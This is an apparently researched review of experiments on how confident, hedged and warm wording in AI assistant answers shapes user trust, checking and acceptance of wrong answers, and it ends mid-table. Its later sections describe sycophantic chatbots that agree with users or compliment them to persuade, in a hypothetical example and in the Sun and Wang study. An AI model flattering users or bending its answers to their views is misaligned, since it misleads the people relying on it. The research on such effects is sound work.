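Later experiments tested the features of powerless speech separately. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that witnesses in a simulated trial seemed most authoritative and attractive when they used few hedges and few hesitations. These features also affected judgements of guilt. *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies* (Hosman, 1989) found that hedges and hesitations each affected how authoritative a speaker seemed. Intensifiers alone didn't make a speaker sound powerless. A message with many intensifiers but few hedges and hesitations made a significantly different impression from one with all the powerless features.

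Hedges and hesitations lower credibility, but this research offers little evidence that "definitely" raises it. The powerful style is close to plain assertion, so if the findings carry over to AI, an assistant that dropped both its hedges and its confidence phrases could sound at least as authoritative as before.

Typed answers rarely contain hesitations such as "uh", so hedges are the main feature that could matter for a chat assistant. Their effect may be smaller in writing. In Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, 115 students read a speech in favour of raising parking fees by $100 a year. Some versions contained 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions. The style had only a small direct effect on whether students supported the increase. The paper also cites an experiment by Sparks, Areni and Cox in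 which a powerful style was more persuasive in an audio recording than in writing. This suggests that wording could matter more for assistants that speak aloud.

The speaker's apparent expertise may matter too. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, hesitations made people less favourable to a message only when its source was highly expert. Expertise also changed the effect of hedges on how authoritative the speaker seemed.

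### What happens when listeners find out

Confidence can make speakers less credible when they turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, showed this in two experiments with fictional witnesses. In the first, 48 students read a trial transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. When the transcript exposed no mistake, students found the confident witness more credible. In other versions, the witness put a thief's departure from the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did, and students found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, adds that an uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident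 one who didn't.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Then they found the uncertain witness more credible, although neither mistake concerned the accident.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by proposing that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration. If a witness is confident about something and turns out to be wrong, listeners learn that her confidence is a poor guide and have reason to doubt the rest of her testimony. They have less reason to doubt it if she had said she was unsure, because the mistake shows her doubts were justified. Young children don't seem to reason this way. In *Accuracy, Confidence,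 and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers, but five- and six-year-olds did not.

Listeners can only respond to errors they discover, so Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could check an adviser's accuracy. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, then received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and modest ones about 30%. Some advisers were always right and others always wrong. Participants could then revise their guesses, and accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100.

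The second of two studies had 377 participants. After each photograph, some learned whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a lottery ticket. The table shows how far participants moved on average from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Modest adviser |
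|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and modest advisers was small enough to be due to chance, and participants followed accurate advisers much more closely than inaccurate ones (82% versus 53%). They also rated confident advisers who were always wrong as the least credible. Without feedback, accuracy made no detectable difference, and participants moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's position. This comes close to demonstrating over-reliance, because confidence increased the influence of wrong advice about as much as that of right advice.

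Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers only slightly more credible than modest ones (3.54 vs. 3.20), yet they moved their guesses about 50% further in response to confident advice.

Confidence also discouraged checking. Participants who could buy feedback did so for about 13% of photographs when the adviser was confident and 32% when he was modest, whether or not he was right. This difference in checking could make an uninformative phrase seem informative. Suppose a user receives 100 confident answers and 100 hedged ones, with 20 wrong in each group, and checks them at those rates. She will find about three errors among the confident answers and six among the hedged ones. If she remembers the errors but forgets how many answers she checked, she will conclude that the assistant's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

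The students in Price and Stone's experiments saw how the stocks performed but still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had little reason to keep track, because they made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The advisers also differed by only 15 percentage points, which may have been too little for the students to notice that one was overconfident. Feedback may therefore protect people from an adviser who is always wrong, but not from one who is usually right and overstates his certainty, which is closer to how most assistants behave.

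Stating confidence in words is riskier for a speaker than showing it through manner, because someone who only looks confident can later deny having claimed anything. In the first experiment in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some participants read what the candidates said about their practice scores, while others watched videos in which only posture and voice conveyed confidence. At first, 68% chose the confident candidate in the written version and 69% in the video version. The researchers then revealed that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among those who had read his claim, but stayed at 67% among those who had only seen his manner.

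A fluent answer without hedges may convey an assistant's confidence in much the way posture conveys a human speaker's. If so, an assistant that said "I'm certain" would lose more trust after an exposed error than one that made a plain assertion, even if readers had found both equally convincing beforehand.

### From human advisers to AI assistants

Participants in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, like people chatting with an assistant, read brief written advice from a source they never met. They also had reason to think the source knew more than they did. But an assistant differs from a human adviser in ways that could make confidence phrases more or less persuasive.

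An assistant may answer hundreds of questions for the same user. Its confidence phrases should have less effect if the user learns how often they accompany mistakes, but repeated use could also strengthen their effect. Psychonomic Society's *The dark side of easy questions* describes an experiment in which mock jurors read a witness's answers with a confidence rating for each. They thought that witnesses whose confidence started high and then fell had answered more questions correctly, by a margin of more than 10%, than witnesses whose confidence rose. A user who begins with easy questions might likewise form a high opinion of an assistant and keep it when the questions get harder. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that advisers who vary their confidence from one prediction to the next can seem more expert, so an assistant that hedges some answers might make its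 confident ones more persuasive.

Users seldom learn which answers were wrong, which should make the effect stronger and longer-lasting. Someone who asks about the cause of a war or the side effects of a medicine is in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback. Even a user who checks may miss the problem. If an assistant's "certain" answers are right 80% of the time, someone who checks three of them has a 51% chance of finding no mistake. Programming is a partial exception, because wrong code often fails when the user runs it.

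An assistant also has no personal reputation to lose in the conversation, which should make its confidence less persuasive if listeners notice. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) argues that confidence persuades partly because the speaker accepts that her reputation will suffer if she is wrong. Participants were more likely to follow a confident adviser than an unconfident one who gave the same advice, but trusted the confident one less after the advice proved wrong. The confident adviser also lost more trust than one whom people had followed for his competence. But reputation can also give experts a reason to bluff, because they risk looking incompetent if they admit uncertainty (Backus and Little, 2018). An assistant without that incentive could in principle admit ignorance more freely, and its confident answers would then deserve more belief.

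An assistant's wording may not match what it knows, and this affects how much harm a confidence phrase does more than how persuasive it is. The same problem can occur with people. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer could make a hesitant eyewitness sound more confident later by telling her she had picked the right person. Her memory would be no better, but a jury would hear only the later confidence. A developer could likewise make an assistant sound surer without making it more accurate. Users who judged it as they judge people would then accept more of its answers, and more of those extra answers would be wrong than if it had sounded surer only when it was right.

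## Confident and hedged wording in AI answers

If people judge an AI assistant as they judge a human adviser, they should be more willing to accept its answers when it says "I'm certain" and less willing when it says "I'm not sure." Experiments support the prediction about hedges much better than the one about confidence phrases.

### What hedges do to right and wrong answers

The best evidence on hedges comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft Copilot's. Half of the AI answers were wrong.

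The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw only plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead. One saw "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or something similar, and the other saw wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI system. The researchers also randomised which answers had a hedge, so hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

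People who saw only plain answers agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. The "I'm not sure" group agreed less often (74.8%) and got more questions right (72.8%). The "It's not clear" group fell in between (77.6% and 67.9%), but chance could explain its differences from the plain group.

The table below separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figures.

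| What participants saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (reached the same answer anyway) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

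Both hedges reduced over-reliance, but people still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers. People without the AI did better on those questions and had the highest overall accuracy (74.2%). An AI that was wrong less often would have helped more.

The hedges also made people reject some right answers. "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance of right answers by 3 points and of wrong answers by about 8. "It's not clear" lowered acceptance by about 12 and 15 points, respectively. Whether a hedge improves users' accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, adding "I'm not sure" to answers at random would help only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time, and adding "It's not clear" would help only below about 57%. If an AI were right 90% of the time, adding "It's not clear" to every answer would lower users' accuracy by about nine points. These are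 rough estimates from only eight questions, but they show why a hedge that helped in this experiment could do harm in a more accurate assistant.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect, which was true over the whole session. On the hedged answers themselves, however, "It's not clear" lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. "I'm not sure" lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

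The plain answers may account for this. People who had seen "I'm not sure" on other answers accepted 56.4% of the wrong answers that had no hedge. Those who had seen "It's not clear" accepted 67.2%, almost the same as people who had seen no hedges. "I'm not sure" may have made people doubt the system as a whole, while "It's not clear" may have made them doubt only the answer it introduced. Participants' explanations fit this interpretation. In the "I'm not sure" group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the "It's not clear" group.

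The hedges changed people's trust ratings less than their behaviour. Neither "I'm not sure" nor "It's not clear" affected how able, honest and well-meaning people thought the system was. Only "I'm not sure" lowered their stated willingness to use it, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

### Plain answers already sound confident

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence phrases, which Kim and colleagues did not, and compared them with plain wording and hedges. The researchers showed 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of countries that few participants would know. Each question was followed by the first few words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's..." or "I think it's...". Without seeing the answer itself, participants said whether they would rely on Marvin or look the capital up later.

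Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when it used a confidence phrase, such as "I'm certain", and when it opened plainly, with words such as "The answer is". When it hedged, they relied on it about 10% of the time. Removing "I'm certain" would therefore have changed reliance very little, because participants took the plain replies to be confident too.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of hedges, because participants had little other information to judge the replies by. Hedges lowered reliance by about 80 points here, but by no more than 14 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people read whole answers with links to sources. The experiment may also understate the effect of confidence phrases, which was small, because participants already relied on nearly 90% of plain replies, leaving little room for an increase. Confidence phrases might matter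 more where people are more sceptical.

Confidence phrases might also make people read less critically without changing whether they agree. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI judgement about whether something in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The judgement came with step-by-step reasoning, and in some cases they had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the wording between hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") and confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

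Readers of the confident version were less likely to report an error in the reasoning than readers of the neutral one. The estimated effect implies that if half of readers would report an error in the neutral version, about 38% would report it in the confident version. Agreement with the AI's verdict and trust in the system were almost the same for both versions, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the difference.

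The finding is some evidence against using confidence phrases, but it doesn't show that they increase over-reliance. The neutral version used mild hedges such as "likely", so it was less confident than a plain assertion. The estimate also combines results for flawed and sound reasoning, and 15.5% of readers wrongly thought the sound reasoning contained an error. Confident wording may have made readers less willing to report any error, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

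### The same phrase in different settings

The same phrase can mean different things to people in different settings. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of trivia game to test how the setting changes people's reactions to identical wording. Each of the three experiments had 50 new participants, who played with more than one AI agent. As before, they saw the start of each reply but never the answer, so the experiments couldn't measure over-reliance.

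In one experiment, two agents both used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I think it's", but one usually sounded confident and the other usually hedged. Participants relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually hedged. They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 20% more often when it came from that agent.

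Participants seem to have judged each phrase against what the agent usually said, just as "not bad" can be high praise from a strict teacher. If so, a guideline that stopped an assistant from saying "I'm certain" could make "I'm pretty sure" more persuasive. However, participants rated the agent that usually hedged as less competent overall (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the confident agent), and 39.8% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent.

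Reliance also varied by subject. Participants relied on moderate phrases about 59% of the time for university mathematics and 50% for law, and on hedged replies 15% of the time for mathematics and 7% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to be good at calculation. Users could therefore rely on an assistant more in mathematics than in law, even if it used the same phrase and was equally accurate in both.

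In the remaining experiment, one agent began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" or "Thank you for the question!" The greetings raised warmth ratings by 33% on average and competence ratings by 8%, but raised reliance by less than 2%. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance linked to how competent people thought an agent was. That difference is between people with different opinions of the agent, so it doesn't show that a greeting can change reliance that much.

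### What models know and what readers infer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities can indicate reasonably well when it is right. Users don't normally see them, so they have to guess from the text whether an answer is right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In two sets of experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams. The first set used explanations that the models gave without special instructions about confidence.

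The researchers used AUC to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people's estimates scored only 59% or 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

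In the second set of experiments, the explanations included "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each step up in stated confidence raised people's estimates for all three models. But the models wrote new explanations for each level, so the content sometimes changed along with the phrase. One hedged explanation, about two carts that collide and stick together, included the mistaken suggestion that the carts might then move in different directions. Readers who doubted the answer may have been responding to that mistake as well as to "I am not completely sure". The shortest versions avoided this problem because they contained only the answer and the phrase.

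Longer explanations also made people more confident. The long versions had a median of about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 54% with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, a difference small enough to be chance. A wordy answer can therefore gain credibility without any confidence phrase, and a guideline that covers only phrases wouldn't prevent this.

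Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They reused their existing ratings rather than building an assistant that did this, and kept only those where the phrase happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. Among these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

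Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. Participants chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing an answer was doubtful didn't help them, because they had no better one. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could search the web, which may be why hedges raised their accuracy.

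### Hedges that follow the errors

When an AI's wording reliably shows whether its answer is right, people quickly learn to go by it. In a longer version of the game with Marvin, Zhou and colleagues showed participants full answers and told them after each of 50 rounds whether they had made the right choice. Half of the answers were wrong. In one group of 25, Marvin always used confidence phrases for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

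A second group saw Marvin make five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds and accepted 73% of those wrong answers. In the last 30 rounds, his wording was completely reliable again, but this group made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, which had instead seen five hedged right answers near the start, made the right choice 98% of the time once the wording became reliable. Confident mistakes therefore did more lasting damage than hedged right answers. The researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so typical users might learn more slowly.

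Real assistants can't hedge only when they are wrong, because they don't know exactly when that is. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, for example as "the pink spiral", and an AI must find it among 24 similar pieces and place it. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen. The study's 210 participants read the exchanges from that person's point of view and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece.

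With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell them from right ones. In another version, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and hedged only the wrong choices. Acceptance of wrong choices fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of right ones. The 42-point drop is partly due to the description, not only to the hedge.

The researchers had used an answer key to place those hedges. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, the benefit was no longer reliable. In this task, the uncertainty measure was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors (an AUC of about 55%). People became more cautious after seeing a hedge but didn't make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

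The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used were much better at identifying errors, with an AUC of at least 75%. An assistant's hedges might therefore be useful on trivia questions but misleading on a puzzle. Newer models still have this problem. Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and found that the models' uncertainty rose when instructions were vague but hardly changed when similar-looking pieces caused more mistakes.

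### Too much certainty, and doubt with little effect

Moderately confident wording can persuade people more than highly confident wording. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate on a slider how strongly they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, then to rate it again after reading an AI response with low, medium or high confidence. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted ratings, but they were less likely to make people switch sides.

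Oddly, people sometimes moved away from the AI's position when it expressed low confidence. Wu and colleagues found that this often happened when people had misunderstood which side the AI was on. Heavily hedged answers may be harder to follow. This could also have affected Kim and colleagues' results, since their hedges replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer.

A small Danish experiment also found limits to the effect of confident wording. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025), from Aalborg University, describes a master's project in which 24 people used a chatbot to answer 20 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot's answers used either confident phrases ("I'm sure that" or "The system has found that") or doubtful ones ("I think maybe" or "The system may have found that"). Participants could also look at Google's top search result.

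People rated the chatbot as more competent when it used confident wording, and they more often chose that version as their main source. On a five-point scale, both confident styles scored 3.40 for competence, while "I think maybe" scored 2.75. But some participants disliked the confident wording, especially when the chatbot gave no support for its claims. One said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." Others found the chatbot more honest when it expressed doubt. The experiment had too few participants to show how common either reaction is. It also had no version without both confidence phrases and hedges, so the higher competence ratings could come from the confidence phrases, the lack of hedges, or both.

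Trust can also fall quickly once people discover a mistake, as it did for the confident witnesses in Tenney and colleagues' experiments. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested several ways of showing an AI's confidence, including percentages, labels and wording combined with sources. Learning that an answer was wrong lowered participants' trust about three times as much as learning that an answer was right raised it.

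Hedges may reduce over-reliance partly by prompting people to check answers. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which participants opened the cited source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. They were also slightly less likely to adopt the hedged answers. Only six people took part, so these results are weak evidence on their own. In Kim and colleagues' much larger experiment, people in the "I'm not sure" group said they had searched the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones, but they weren't measurably more likely to open the links in the hedged answers.

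Other ways of expressing doubt may not work like a hedge. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read paragraphs of advice under different disclaimer conditions. They generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer, with an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5. A general warning that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it can't help users decide which ones to check, whereas a hedge on a particular answer could.

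More precise signals of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that showed how uncertain an AI was about different parts of its answer. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at finding errors. Marking it on relations between items made people less likely to click on links or search the web, perhaps because they treated the display as a replacement for checking. These were visual displays, so the results might not apply to phrases such as "I'm not sure".

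### Have confidence phrases and hedges been tested separately?

A style guideline could require an assistant to stop saying "definitely" or to say "I'm not sure" more often. Evidence for one change doesn't justify the other, so confident and hedged wording each need a separate comparison with plain answers.

Researchers have tested hedged answers against plain ones fairly well. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that removing "I'm not sure" makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer and slightly more likely to accept a right one.

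There is much less evidence on adding confidence phrases. Zhou and colleagues' first game made the comparison needed, with plain wording, and found almost no difference, but it had only 25 participants and didn't show them any answers. Park and colleagues compared confident wording with mild hedges, while Wu and colleagues and the Aalborg students compared it with less confident wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested both "I am sure" and ordinary explanations, but with different participants.

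None of these experiments shows that adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer makes people accept more wrong answers.

The table compares what each experiment found. A dash means that the main results don't include that outcome.

| Experiment | Wording compared | Rated trust | Reliance on answers overall | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure" and plain answers in the same group | Willingness to use the system was lower than in the plain-only group | 73% hedged, 80% plain | 48% hedged, 56% plain | 89% hedged, 92% plain |
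| Zhou and colleagues, first game | Confidence phrases, plain openings and hedges | — | About 90%, 90% and 10% | — | — |
| Zhou and colleagues, REL-A.I. | Moderate phrases from a confident or a hedging agent | Hedging agent seemed less competent | About 5 points higher for the hedging agent | — | — |
| Steyvers and colleagues | "I am sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" | Estimated chance of a right answer rose with stated confidence | — | — | — |
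| Park and colleagues | Confident wording and mild hedges | No clear change | No clear change in agreement | — | — |
| Wu and colleagues | Low, medium and high confidence | — | Medium confidence changed beliefs most | — | — |
| Aalborg students, in Witten | Confident and doubtful wording | Confident chatbot seemed more competent | More people chose the confident chatbot as their main source | — | — |
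| Sohn and colleagues | "I'm not sure" and no hedge | — | 7 to 10 points lower with the hedge | — | — |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Original messages, and descriptions with hedges on wrong choices | — | — | 78% originally, 36% with the changes | 74% with the changes |

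## Warm wording and acceptance of wrong answers

Users may find it harder to doubt an assistant that is kind to them. Friendly greetings barely changed reliance in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, but the game couldn't show whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers.

### What tends to change along with warmth

Suppose a nurse with a cold asks an assistant about antibiotics and says she thinks they will help. A warm reply might begin "Sorry you're feeling so rough" and then explain that antibiotics don't work on colds. A sycophantic reply would agree with her. A personalized reply might explain by comparing her cold to infections she treats at work. A more humanlike reply might be spoken aloud or include a phrase like "I looked into this".

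An experiment that changes several features of a reply at once can't show which one affected whether the user accepted the answer. Friendly replies tend to be longer, for example, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer. To isolate warmth, researchers have to keep the facts and the recommendation the same and change only the friendly wording. Comparing a model trained to be warm with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate warmth, because the training can also make the model less accurate.

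"Warm" can mean cheerful or sympathetic. The two experiments that come closest to isolating warmth used praise and emojis, which are closer to cheerfulness. Praising a user's question also borders on flattery.

### A test with right and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran the most direct test. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each question appeared with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. The answer was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three.

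The researchers chose questions that have a tempting wrong answer on the web. One asked which non-primates were the first to show they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study. The chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants, which feature in a more famous 2006 study.

Each participant used either a neutral or a warm chatbot for the whole session. To keep the information the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm answers 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.78. Both scores are above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one.

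Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. But most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical users.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants questioned the chatbot, consulted another AI tool or visited an ordinary website. Checking seemed to depend mainly on personal habit, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Warmth also had no detectable effect on accuracy, but when the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version significantly more often.

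At the end, participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only seven mentioned its warmth, three as a reason to trust it and four negatively, including one who said the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influenced people subconsciously, but participants may instead have noticed the tone and not thought it worth mentioning.

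### Did warmth matter more when the chatbot was wrong?

The table shows how much warmth changed participants' odds of choosing the chatbot's answer. Someone who accepts half of the answers has odds of 1, because she accepts one answer for each one she rejects. If her odds double, she accepts two for each one she rejects, or 67% of the answers.

| Chatbot's answers | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Standard error | p-value | Odds of agreeing multiplied by |
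|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | 0.33 | .030 | 2.1 |
| Right | 0.66 | 0.35 | .057 | 1.9 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.27 | .077 | 1.6 |

The effect is statistically significant for wrong answers and just misses significance for right ones. Yazan and colleagues therefore emphasise that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. They suggest that wrong answers conflicted with what participants found elsewhere, and that warmth led them to agree when they were unsure.

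But the two effects are almost the same size. Showing that warmth matters more for wrong answers would require a test of the difference between the effects, which the paper doesn't report. The difference is 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 if we treat the two estimates as independent. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that warmth made people worse at spotting errors. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

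The researchers predicted that a warm style would make people agree with the chatbot more in general, not only when its answers were wrong. The result for all answers tests this most directly, and it wasn't significant. The paper doesn't mention preregistration (publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data).

The paper's main results include eight analyses of warmth, covering agreement, accuracy and checking, and only one gave a p-value below .05. If warmth had no effect and the eight tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one such result by chance alone. The tests overlap, so this figure is rough, but it is a good reason to want a replication.

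The estimates also adjust for how much participants trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants reported both after seeing the chatbot's answers, so the warm wording could have influenced what they said. If it made the chatbot seem more capable, for example, the adjustment would remove part of the wording's effect on acceptance. Such adjustments can also create an apparent effect where there is none. A simple comparison of how many wrong answers each group accepted would be easier to interpret.

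Participants who used the warm chatbot agreed with more of its wrong answers, but they weren't measurably less accurate on those questions. This can happen because each question had four options, so a participant could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Some of the extra over-reliance may have come from people who would have got the question wrong anyway.

### Warmth combined with personalization

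The same three researchers got a very different result in *Personalized to Persuade*. Their 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget that would cover the project's risks but leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

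The experiment compared four versions of the assistant in a two-by-two design. The assistant was either neutral or warm, and it either did or didn't contextualize its explanations by relating them to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The warm versions praised the participant's questions and used emojis. All four versions used the same arguments against the experts.

The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell. That drop doesn't directly show how much participants believed the assistant. The table gives the average drop in points, adjusted for differences between participants.

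| | Neutral assistant | Warm assistant | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without contextualization | 11.75 | 4.04 | −7.71 (p = .022) |
| With contextualization | 4.16 | 8.15 | +3.99 (p = .235) |
| Average | 7.96 | 6.10 | −1.86 (p = .431) |

The −1.86 in the bottom row could make warmth look unimportant because it is the midpoint between a fairly large decrease and a smaller increase, which partly cancel out. In the same way, a drug that lowered blood pressure by 10 points in men and raised it by 10 points in women would have an average effect of zero in a group with equal numbers of each.

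There is good evidence that the effect of warmth depended on contextualization, because the effects without it (−7.71 points) and with it (+3.99 points) differed significantly (p = .014). The evidence that warmth made the contextualized assistant more persuasive is much weaker, since chance could easily explain the 3.99-point increase.

To explain why the friendly tone made the assistant less persuasive, the researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. They didn't test either explanation. The warm replies were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth without contextualization was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for readability. But the warm wording itself changed the readability, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

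Warmth didn't detectably change how comfortable participants felt relying on the assistant, how honest and unbiased they thought it was, or what they decided. Among participants who had first approved the budget, 57.1% of those with a neutral assistant and 57.0% of those with a warm one switched to rejecting it. With samples of this size, the true difference could still be up to about 11 points in either direction.

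These decisions show that the assistant influenced people, but not that they over-relied on it. The city was fictional and the question had no right answer, so participants who switched weren't making a mistake.

Personalization can have a much larger effect on decisions when it changes the argument itself. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three similarly attractive stocks, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. In some conversations, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the participant's background and values. This raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, although they didn't rate the AI as measurably more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

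Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. This is only indirect evidence about warmth, because matching a reserved person's style might mean being less warm. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment on charitable giving in which an AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent it seemed to people but not how much they donated.

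Contextualization had the opposite effect in *Personalized to Persuade*, making the neutral assistant less persuasive. It added analogies and references to the participant's background but left the arguments unchanged. The additions lengthened replies by about 21 words and did not address the budget, so they may have diluted the case against the experts.

### Warmth combined with agreement

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested compliments and agreement separately. In their experiment, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot gave both sides throughout, while others shifted towards the participant's stated view. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot complimented participants, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or kept a neutral, professional tone.

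Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Neutral tone | Compliments |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both sides throughout | 3.71 | 4.03 |
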